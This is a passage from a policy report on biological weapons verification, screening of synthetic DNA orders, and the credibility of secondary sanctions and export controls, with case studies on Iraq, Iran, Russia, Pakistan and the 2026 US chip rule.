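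The arrangement failed when the three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories. When the talks lapsed in the mid-1990s, Russia's military laboratories, which the Western governments most wanted to see, were still closed. The earlier visits had shown that experts could recognise a suspicious plant once they were inside, but Russia could end the process without penalty by failing to agree on the next step.

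### UN inspectors and the Al Hakam plant

Inspectors in Iraq had much stronger rights, because the 1991 ceasefire terms that opened Iraq's nuclear sites also covered biological ones. They first visited Al Hakam, an isolated plant south-west of Baghdad, in September 1991. Iraq said the plant made animal feed. The inspectors noticed heavy security and widely spaced buildings, which were odd for a feed factory, but they found no weapons.

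The best evidence came from Iraq's suppliers. Foreign sales records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients on which laboratories culture microbes. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. Unlike microbes, growth medium does not multiply, so inspectors could compare what Iraq had bought with what it could show it had used, much as nuclear inspectors account for nuclear material.

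In July 1995, almost four years after the inspectors' first visit, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads. The inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996.

Inspectors never managed to account for all of Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed them in 1991, but it had few records to prove it. Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments treated the missing quantities as a sign that weapons might remain. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. It also found that two trailers the CIA had identified as mobile weapons laboratories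 were almost certainly for making hydrogen, which Iraq used in weather balloons. Inspectors had used trade records to show that Iraq had lied about its past activities, but they had no comparable way to confirm that it had stopped.

### The protocol of 2001

While the inspectors were working in Iraq, the convention's members were negotiating a protocol that would have created a permanent inspectorate. The talks began in 1995, and in the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some other sites. A new organisation would have visited declared sites chosen at random, asked about doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations.

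On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not save it. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, would put trade secrets and biodefence work at risk, and could weaken export controls.

A rough calculation supports the argument about cheats, at least for the random visits. Suppose governments had declared 2,000 sites, inspectors had visited 100 of them at random each year, and a visit to a site with a secret weapons programme had a 30 percent chance of revealing something suspicious. Inspectors would have had a 1.5 percent chance of detecting that programme in any one year, or about 14 percent over ten years. Random visits could not have detected a programme at a site the government had not declared.

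The protocol's defenders replied that it was not designed to detect every violation. It would have made cheating more awkward, because a government would have had to risk visits to its best laboratories or omit them from its declaration. An omission is much easier to prove than an intention to build weapons, and it would have given other governments a reason to request an investigation. This is a good answer, but it depends on governments being willing to make such requests, and their record under the chemical treaty is discouraging.

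The defenders also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits, partly to satisfy the drug industry. The United States had therefore helped create some of the weaknesses it was complaining about.

Drug companies had reason to worry about their secrets. A microbial strain can be very valuable to the company that developed it, and someone could copy it from a sample small enough to carry out unnoticed. But the protocol allowed managed access, and chemical companies were already subject to inspections under similar rules. Biodefence may have mattered more to Washington than trade secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects, and critics suspected that the government had rejected the protocol to avoid having to explain them.

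The concern about export controls was that countries such as Iran would use the new organisation to challenge the Australia Group's restrictions. But many of America's European allies also belonged to the group and were ready to accept the text.

The United States was largely right that the protocol would not detect violations reliably. That does not mean having no inspectors was better, and the United States offered no alternative multilateral inspection system. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, which angered its allies so much that the convention's review conference adjourned for a year. The convention's members have not negotiated a binding inspection system since.

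### The talks in Geneva

The current working group has a much looser task. The 2022 review conference set it up to recommend ways of strengthening the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. It will report to the next review conference in 2027. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the Washington non-profit NTI, the group had five negotiating days left after its August session, less than one for each area.

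The delegations made progress in August on a mechanism for reviewing new science, including on how often it would report. None of the progress NTI describes would provide for inspections. Controls on transfers of biological goods remained "deeply contested".

The last session opened on 7 December 2026 without an agreed final report. In his message to it, Guterres said the convention also lacked a permanent body to assess scientific developments and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, The Brussels Times reports. Those two gaps are probably easier to fill than the lack of verification. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, but governments have less reason to block a scientific panel because it does not threaten anyone's laboratories.

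The United States has softened its position since 2001, at least in public. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work. Software might help analysts compare trade records, publications and satellite images, and the Al Hakam case suggests such comparisons could be valuable. But the software would still need records that governments are willing to hand over, and somebody would have to visit suspicious sites.

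### The dispute over the Australia Group

The argument about transfers is older than the working group. Article III of the convention bars members from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X requires them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Members of the Australia Group say they license exports to comply with Article III. Iran, Cuba and many other developing countries say the group's controls violate Article X.

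The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. When one member refuses a sale, it informs the others, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it. Otherwise a buyer could try another country. To the buyer, though, this can look like a cartel, because a vaccine institute that one government has turned down may find every other major supplier reluctant and may never learn why.

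Some critics want an international procedure for countries to challenge export refusals. Members of the group object that refusals often rest on intelligence they cannot share, and that each state must keep the final decision over its own exports. According to NTI, some delegations in August again prioritized access for peaceful purposes, while others prioritized states' authority over their exports.

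Members also say that they refuse very few applications. That may well be true, but a count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to fail, and suppliers who avoided a country because of the paperwork. It also leaves out delays, which can matter a great deal to a laboratory during an outbreak. Members could answer much of the criticism, without revealing any intelligence, by publishing how many applications they receive from each region, how many they refuse and how long decisions take.

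The dispute over the Australia Group is partly about membership. India criticised export control groups for years as clubs of rich countries, then joined this one in 2018. Its exporters already needed licences under Indian law, and membership gave the government a say in the group's common control lists. Iran has no realistic prospect of being admitted.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Customs officers cannot recognise a dangerous organism by looking at a tube, and a laboratory that uses DNA synthesis may not need to obtain the organism at all. Synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send as computer files. Most of these customers are doing ordinary research or making medicines. The companies can check each order before they make the DNA, which no inspector could do.

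Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to control the trade in synthetic DNA. The convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and Resolution 1540 extends the duty to keeping weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. They make a strong case that the treaty covers synthetic DNA, but a weaker one that governments must require screening, because a duty to take effective measures lets each government choose them. Two of the four authors work for an organisation that provides screening tools.

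Screening has two parts. In sequence screening, software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In customer screening, the supplier checks who is buying. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent national and industry rules largely agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, also check that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

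A match usually comes from a legitimate order, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need DNA from dangerous pathogens. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a month, the software flags 1 percent of them, and an employee spends half an hour on each flagged order. That comes to 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. A large company can easily absorb this cost, but employing even one qualified reviewer may put a small company at a serious disadvantage.

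Screening is also aimed mainly at individuals and small groups. A government with its own synthesis laboratories does not have to order from anyone, so screening would probably have made little difference to a programme as large as the Soviet one.

Published tests have found that suppliers' screening often fails to stop orders that it should. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of these tests. Major suppliers have updated their software since the tests, and the United States has decided to have a government agency test both the software and the suppliers.

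### How much of the market is covered

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen, according to Zakaria and colleagues. That is less than 10 percent of the companies but probably a much larger share of the DNA, because the 69 include the biggest suppliers. Many of these belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80 percent of world capacity.

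That figure comes from the industry, and estimates of the market are too inconsistent to check it. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts the world market at 7.16 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, in 2023. Zakaria and colleagues give $5.95 billion for 2026. Even at the 19 percent annual growth they project for the coming years, $1 billion in 2023 would reach only about $1.7 billion by 2026, so the two estimates must cover different products.

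Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or the machines for making it to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the total stayed at 700 companies, at least 560 would have to screen, about 490 more than now show that they do. Some of those 490 may already screen without advertising it.

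Monrad and colleagues also want public information to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes the 80 percent goal hard for outsiders to verify. A regulator could address this by auditing the companies confidentially and publishing only the total.

Companies that do not screen can charge less and deliver faster, which puts suppliers that screen voluntarily at a disadvantage and helps to explain why many of them support a legal requirement. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in the United States in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

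### Which governments require screening

Export controls are the oldest legal basis for screening. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that suppliers in more than 50 countries have long had to screen because they need a licence to export certain sequences. Rules written specifically for DNA synthesis are newer, and most are still voluntary or unfinished.

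| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they buy from | Loss of federal funding; liability for defrauding the government |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue |
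| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024; ministers are considering a law | All suppliers and users, voluntarily | None under the guidance |
| New Zealand | Bill before parliament, but stalled | Suppliers, if it passes | Offences set out in the bill |
| China | General biosecurity and export laws; no national screening guidance | Large suppliers that have joined the industry consortium, voluntarily | None specific to screening |

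Neither the European Union nor New Zealand has yet passed its screening law, so Zakaria and colleagues are generous in classing both as "adopters".

The American policy is the most detailed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, to replace a weaker framework from 2024. Scientists with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves.

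A violation can bring a university an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for it, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. The government can also reach universities much more easily than it can reach hundreds of suppliers abroad.

The policy does not cover private buyers. Many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems, but nothing requires them to. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market, and NTI wants Congress to merge them early in its next term. A law would also last longer than an executive policy, which a later president can rewrite. NIST's work under the policy depends on available funding.

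American rules can affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to these customers, so Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. The foreign direct product rule also reaches foreign suppliers, but through American technology instead of American customers. The one-half estimate assumes a rule for the whole American market, so the November policy alone will affect fewer orders.

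The EU's proposal is broader than the American policy. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions. But the proposal is moving slowly. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only their first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026. The screening rules are part of a large bill on European biotechnology's competitiveness, so disagreements about other parts could delay them. New Zealand's bill has stalled in this way over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

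RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and a mandatory rule. Any such comparison depends heavily on the unknown chance of a rare disaster. Suppose a mandatory rule cost Europe €50 million a year and an engineered pandemic would cost it €1 trillion. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of that pandemic by one in 20,000. Many experts would find a reduction of that size plausible, but nobody could measure it.

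Under British guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said in August that ministers were considering new legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require checks that customers are legitimate.

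By Zhang's figures, China accounts for about 13 percent of the world market. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the largest market without national guidance on screening. Two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Chinese researchers are also arguing for a wider system. In *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) argue that regulators need new tools to supplement, and gradually replace, fixed lists of organisms, and they present screening as a way to meet that need.

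Chinese and American suppliers have accepted the same industry standard even though their governments share little information about suspicious customers. Other countries can adopt an international technical standard for screening, published in 2024, without appearing to follow Washington. No country has to adopt it, though, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is.

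### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Researchers like these machines because they do not have to wait for a delivery. For a regulator, each machine is in effect another small supplier, whose operator and customer may be the same person. If synthesis moves from a few hundred companies to thousands of laboratories, a system that relies on companies checking orders will cover less of it.

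The new American policy deals with this by building the check into the machine. Federally funded buyers may purchase only machines that will not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, and limited offline use must meet conditions that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of the machines. The EU's proposal would also require built-in screening, while Britain's guidance is voluntary for manufacturers.

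Putting the duty on manufacturers makes sense because there are far fewer of them than laboratories. The approach is similar to building location checks into AI chips, but it goes further because the synthesiser will not run without permission. Laboratories have reasons to dislike this, since a company may not want to send an unpublished drug design to an outside screener, and a researcher may lose a day's work when the connection fails.

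Encryption can reduce the first problem by letting a screener check a sequence without reading it, and some screening systems already do this. The second problem is harder because the more freely a machine works offline, the less a regulator can learn about what it makes. NIST will have to decide how much offline use to allow, and its tests will need to cover the machines as well as the screening software.

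## Making secondary sanctions credible

American rules on DNA screening can reach a foreign supplier because it wants American customers. Secondary sanctions apply similar pressure by penalizing persons or states in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party, even outside the sanctioning state's ordinary jurisdiction. Their targets can include banks and traders that have broken no law where they operate. A trader in Dubai may have little to fear from local export law, but its bank has a lot to lose if it can no longer make payments in dollars.

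### Sanctions, blacklists and penalties on states

| Penalty | Who faces it | What triggers it | What the target can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary sanctions | Americans, and foreigners whose deal has a link to the United States | Breaking an American ban | Money, through fines; liberty, in criminal cases |
| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks, firms and people | Dealing with a sanctioned party, with or without an American link | Accounts at American banks, or all business with Americans |
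| Export blacklisting, such as the Entity List | Named foreign firms and institutions | A US finding that the firm endangers national security or foreign policy | American goods, and some foreign goods made with American technology |
| Penalties on a state | A whole country | Its government's conduct | Aid, market access or easy export licensing |

Primary sanctions cover foreigners' transactions with any American link, and paying in dollars can be enough, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for lawyers. Foreigners can also be liable for "causing" an American to violate sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars through New York for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank was prosecuted for violating primary sanctions, though people often cite the case as an example of secondary ones.

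In a case like that, prosecutors have to show that the bank broke American law, but to impose a secondary sanction, the US Treasury only has to conclude that a foreign bank handled a transaction covered by the sanctions. The 2023 order on banks that serve Russia's war industry does not require the bank to have known what it was handling, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base*. The Treasury can therefore act quickly, but a careful bank has less protection from a mistake, so it may turn away lawful business too.

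### How the pressure reaches a firm with no American office

Suppose a company in Istanbul sells machine parts to a Russian arms factory for lira, and has no American staff, suppliers or customers. Kenyon concedes in *Secondary Sanctions* that the United States cannot tell such a company what to do in its own country. But it can forbid Americans to do business with the company.

Being cut off from American business would not worry a company that has none, so the Treasury puts pressure on its bank. Most banks outside the United States make dollar payments through correspondent accounts, which they hold at American banks. When a Turkish importer pays a Korean supplier in dollars, for example, an American bank usually takes the money from the Turkish bank's account and credits the Korean bank's. A Turkish bank that lost its correspondent accounts would have to send its dollar payments through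 another foreign bank, which would risk losing its own accounts by helping.

The American regulation on banks that serve Iran, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows the Treasury to impose strict conditions on a foreign bank's correspondent accounts at American banks or to prohibit those accounts entirely. The Treasury then publishes the bank's name, which warns other banks. The Istanbul company's bank would probably close the company's account long before that, because the fees from one exporter are worth far less than the bank's dollar business.

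Losing access to American technology can affect a firm that depends on it just as quickly. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had illegally sold American technology to Iran and then misled investigators about whether it had disciplined the staff involved. It could not make its products without American chips, and within a month it said its main operations had stopped. The United States lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. But President Donald Trump had publicly promised during the talks to get ZTE back into business, so other firms could also conclude that a penalty was negotiable.

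Technology controls can also apply to later owners of the goods. Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing, a data centre's later owner may need a licence even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. But this pressure works only on firms that need American products, and a broker who sells ordinary electronics can usually find another supplier.

### Certainty, speed and a way out

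A firm that cares only about money will avoid a forbidden deal if the loss it expects is greater than the gain. If G is the gain, L the loss from punishment and p the chance of punishment, the condition is:

p × L > G, or L > G ÷ p

If a broker would earn $20 million on a shipment and the chance of punishment is 5 percent, only a loss above $400 million will deter the broker (20 ÷ 0.05). At 25 percent, any loss above $80 million is enough. Confiscating the profit as well makes little difference when punishment is unlikely, since the additional loss would still have to exceed $380 million in the 5 percent case.

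A broker's risk of being punished for a prohibited shipment depends on both investigators and politicians. If investigators discover half of these shipments and their government punishes a tenth of those they discover, the risk is 5 percent. If the government punished half of the discovered shipments, the risk would be 25 percent, without any improvement in detection.

Few brokers have $400 million to lose, and a shell company with $1 million in the bank can lose only that much, however large the penalty on paper. This is a good reason to threaten its bank instead. A bank that would earn $200,000 from handling the payments, and whose dollar business is worth $100 million, should refuse if it thinks the chance of losing that business is above 0.2 percent. A tiny bank whose dollar business is worth $400,000 would take the same deal unless it thought the chance was above 50 percent.

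A delayed penalty also deters less. If the broker discounts future losses by 20 percent a year, a loss five years from now counts for about 40 percent as much as one today, so the penalty needed at a 25 percent chance rises from $80 million to about $200 million. A broker who ships every three months could also complete 20 shipments in those five years.

Finally, the penalty has to be reversible. A bank that expects to stay on a sanctions list whatever it does has no reason to drop its forbidden customers, who may be the only ones it has left. If it can get off the list by dropping them, the penalty keeps working after the Treasury has imposed it.

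Punishment is fairly rare in practice. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, issued only 14 enforcement actions across all its sanctions programmes in 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. But that count excludes the people and firms that OFAC added to its sanctions lists, and for a foreign bank a listing can be much worse than a fine.

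### Iran's banks and oil buyers before 2015

The campaign against Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement is the best-known success of secondary sanctions. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists the two main American laws in its chronology. The first, from July 2010, let the Treasury close the American accounts of foreign banks that did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks. The second, from 31 December 2011, extended the threat to foreign banks dealing with Iran's central bank, which collected most of the country's oil money.

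The second law exempted a country's banks from sanctions if the country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil. The State Department reviewed each country's record every 180 days. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey cut their purchases enough to qualify. From February 2013 they also had to keep their payments to Iran in local accounts, where Iran could spend the money mainly on local goods.

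Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The European Union had bought roughly 600,000 of those barrels before it imposed its own embargo in 2012, so secondary sanctions can explain at most about 800,000 of the lost 1.4 million. Even that overstates their effect, because the EU also stopped its insurers from covering Iranian cargoes bound for Asia. An EU decision also cut Iranian banks off in March 2012 from SWIFT, the messaging network that most international banks use for payment instructions.

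The Treasury had to punish very few banks. In July 2012 it closed American accounts to Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and Bank of Kunlun in China. Elaf then cut its ties with the Iranian bank concerned, and the Treasury lifted the penalty in May 2013. Kunlun belonged to a Chinese state oil company and did little business with Americans, so it carried on. It became a main channel for China's payments to Iran, and China in effect sacrificed this one small bank to protect its large ones.

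*Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* also measures the wider damage, using an index of sanctions intensity from 1989 to 2020 built from newspaper coverage. It estimates that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year instead of about 3. The estimate covers every kind of sanction over three decades, so it cannot isolate the effect of the bank measures.

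The sanctions also did not stop Iran's nuclear programme while they were in force. Iran more than doubled its installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013, to about 19,000. But it accepted limits in an interim deal in November 2013 and in the full agreement of July 2015, mainly in return for sanctions relief. This depended on Iran believing that Washington would lift the sanctions, which became much harder to believe after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed them.

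### Russia's payments after December 2023

On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden authorised the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. At first the measure mostly concerned the arms industry, related sectors and certain goods. In June 2024 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone the United States had blacklisted under its main Russia order (Fernandez and Caballero, 2024, *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*). The wider definition included Russia's largest banks.

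Turkey's exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024, to $2.1 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. Over the first half of the year they fell 28.3 percent, to $4.16 billion, according to Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). Exports were about $2.1 billion in each quarter, which suggests that they dropped once and then settled at a lower level.

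Most of the lost trade was probably harmless. Turkish exports of goods with military uses to Russia and its neighbours fell by about $62 million in the first quarter, or 40 percent, to $93 million. Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by about $1 billion, so military-use goods made up roughly 6 percent of the loss at most. Turkish banks seem to have refused payments for all kinds of goods because that was easier than checking each one. But the fall in military-use goods looks genuine, because Turkey did not make up for it by sending more of them to Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan or Georgia.

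The public evidence is weaker for the Emirates and Central Asia. In Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal's *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*, the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, said that money moving between Russia and Turkey, the Emirates and Kazakhstan had declined. He had access to banks' own reports, but he was also defending his department's policy.

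*Russia's weak spot*, a study by Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński from a Warsaw think tank, reports that several Chinese banks stopped serving Russian customers. Chinese customs figures show that exports to Russia fell about 16 percent in March 2024 from a year earlier but rose about 4 percent over the whole year. Russia's total imports fell by only about 8 percent in the first eight months of 2024, according to the same study, so traders had evidently found other ways to pay.

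Russian companies turned to small banks in third countries that were not afraid of losing access to the American market, although these banks were often less reliable (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). This is what the deterrence calculation would predict, and Iran had used the Bank of Kunlun in the same way. The Treasury appears not to have sanctioned a foreign bank under the 2023 order until January 2025, when it sanctioned Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan. The threat alone had kept many large banks away from Russia for a year, but small banks had that year to build up their business.

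### What the quantitative studies measure

A fall in trade after a threat does not prove that the threat caused it. Turkish exporters, for example, might have sold less because Russian customers had less money. Two studies use Russian customs records to separate these possible causes, although neither tests the December 2023 order.

In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) studied bans on exports to Russia by nine authorities, including the United States, the EU and Japan. Their data cover about 72,000 pairs of a product and a supplying country that became subject to bans in 2022 and 2023. They compared trade about to be banned with other trade, month by month. They controlled for changes that affected all of a country's exports to Russia, such as a consumer boycott, and for changes in Russian demand for a particular product.

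Exports to Russia fell many months before they were banned, and exports that were never banned fell too. For instance, if the United States had banned a type of pump and Japan had not, Japanese sales of that pump also tended to decline, presumably because exporters expected Japan to follow. The bans imposed after April 2022, and the threat of more, reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over the two years, or about six weeks of prewar imports. Two-thirds of that loss came from goods that were never banned.

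Over-compliance can therefore do more than the formal rules, but its effect fades. Egorov and colleagues found that the effect on unbanned goods weakened in later waves, as exporters learned which products were safe. They also found that shipments through countries such as China, Turkey and Kazakhstan rose before the bans took effect, so advance warning of the bans gave evaders time to prepare too. The exporters in this study feared their own governments' laws, so traders in countries that have imposed no sanctions may react less strongly.

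*Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, by Jiao and Wei, examines the effects of Russian banks losing access to SWIFT in 2022 and of Western banks leaving Russia. Removing the first seven banks from SWIFT cut Russia's imports from the EU and the United States by 24.2 percent, and removing three more cut them by a further 36.7 percent. The departure of Western banks had a larger effect, a fall of 48.8 percent. Most of those banks left without an order from their governments.

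Financial measures, unlike Western trade bans, also reduced Russia's trade with countries that had not joined the sanctions, though the effect there was generally smaller. China's exports to Russia, for example, fell by less than 5 percent after the first SWIFT removals. Jiao and Wei trace part of the difference to payment in other currencies, especially the Chinese renminbi, and found no important role for barter. Their results support putting pressure on banks, but removal from a payment network may not have the same effect as the threat of a penalty. Secondary sanctions could have a smaller effect because a foreign bank can choose to take the risk, or a larger one because they threaten banks that Western governments cannot otherwise reach.

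### Pakistan after the Khan disclosures

The United States has often waived penalties on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then allowed a waiver after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left, and added sanctions when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It lifted most of these within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

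When Khan confessed in February 2004, the United States accepted Pakistan's claim that he had acted alone. Four months later it named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to obtain American weapons, and in 2005 it agreed to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. Pakistan never let American investigators question Khan directly. The sanctions Washington imposed in 2009 targeted people and companies in Khan's network, not the Pakistani state.

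The decision not to punish Pakistan was defensible at the time. American forces in Afghanistan depended on supply routes through Pakistan, and an economic crisis in a country with nuclear weapons could have been dangerous. Pakistan had also shut down Khan's sales and shared some of what he told its investigators. But other governments could see that a country's usefulness to Washington mattered more than the nuclear technology its laboratories had supplied. Detection had become certain, but the chance of punishment was still close to zero, which left little deterrent.

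### The suspended rule on affiliates

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, applied a 50 percent ownership test. The test counted indirect and combined holdings, so it covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another (BIS, 2025). BIS no longer had to find and list each subsidiary, which should have made punishment more certain and much faster.

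BIS's Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. On 30 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a television interview that the government would suspend it for a year, and BIS followed with the formal notice, according to ArentFox Schiff. Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* notes that the suspension was part of a trade truce with China but covered affiliates everywhere. The same week, BIS removed several entities from the China section of the Entity List, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

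The rule was still not in force in early December 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027. China made matching concessions for the same period. It continued to suspend a ban on exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and trade and investment bans on certain American firms, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

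Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. It suspended those controls as part of the truce in which Washington suspended the rule. For an American carmaker, that was probably worth far more than a tighter Entity List. But a listed Chinese company now has good reason to think that the next strict rule will also become a bargaining chip, and that it can keep buying through a subsidiary until then. Exporters may also hesitate to pay for tracing their customers' owners if the duty to do so is imposed and suspended every few months.

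### What the 2026 chip rule threatens

The November 2026 chip rule adds a threat against governments. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider consequences including restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export control system. Commerce could also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

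By early December 2026, Commerce had not publicly used any of the country-wide measures as a punishment. Washington blacklisted seven firms in November, but that penalised companies rather than a state. Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries the rule singles out already need a licence for most advanced chips, so a new licence requirement is a more serious threat to countries that do not face one yet, such as Japan. The equivalent threat to Malaysia and the others would be to start refusing licences.

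The heaviest penalty on the list is the least credible. The United States bought more than $40 billion of goods from Malaysia in 2024, many of them semiconductors that American manufacturers need. Malaysian officials know that blocking a large part of that trade over a few hundred smuggled servers would hurt American factories too. They would be more likely to believe a threat to delay chip licences for a few months, because that would cost the United States much less.

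The threat is also vague about what counts as tolerating evasion. Malaysia has said that it cannot enforce the American rules without the names of chip importers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. A government that has asked for records and not received them is hard to distinguish from one that is stalling. Some vagueness can be useful because people avoid more than they have to, as the study of Russian imports suggests. But a government that cannot tell what would satisfy Washington may decide that it will be blamed whatever it does.

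Malaysia cares about access to American chips and investment. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry, and pointed to a $15 billion Google project, according to The Straits Times. Urging the Commerce Department to help Malaysia, the American senator Tom Cotton similarly wrote that Malaysian officials were tightening controls to keep their access to advanced chips (Cotton, 2025). He suggested helping them screen data-centre investors and their owners, and giving faster customs clearance to chips with built-in protection against diversion. Faster clearance is a good idea because honest traders would notice it every week, whereas a penalty on the country may never come.

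### The objections

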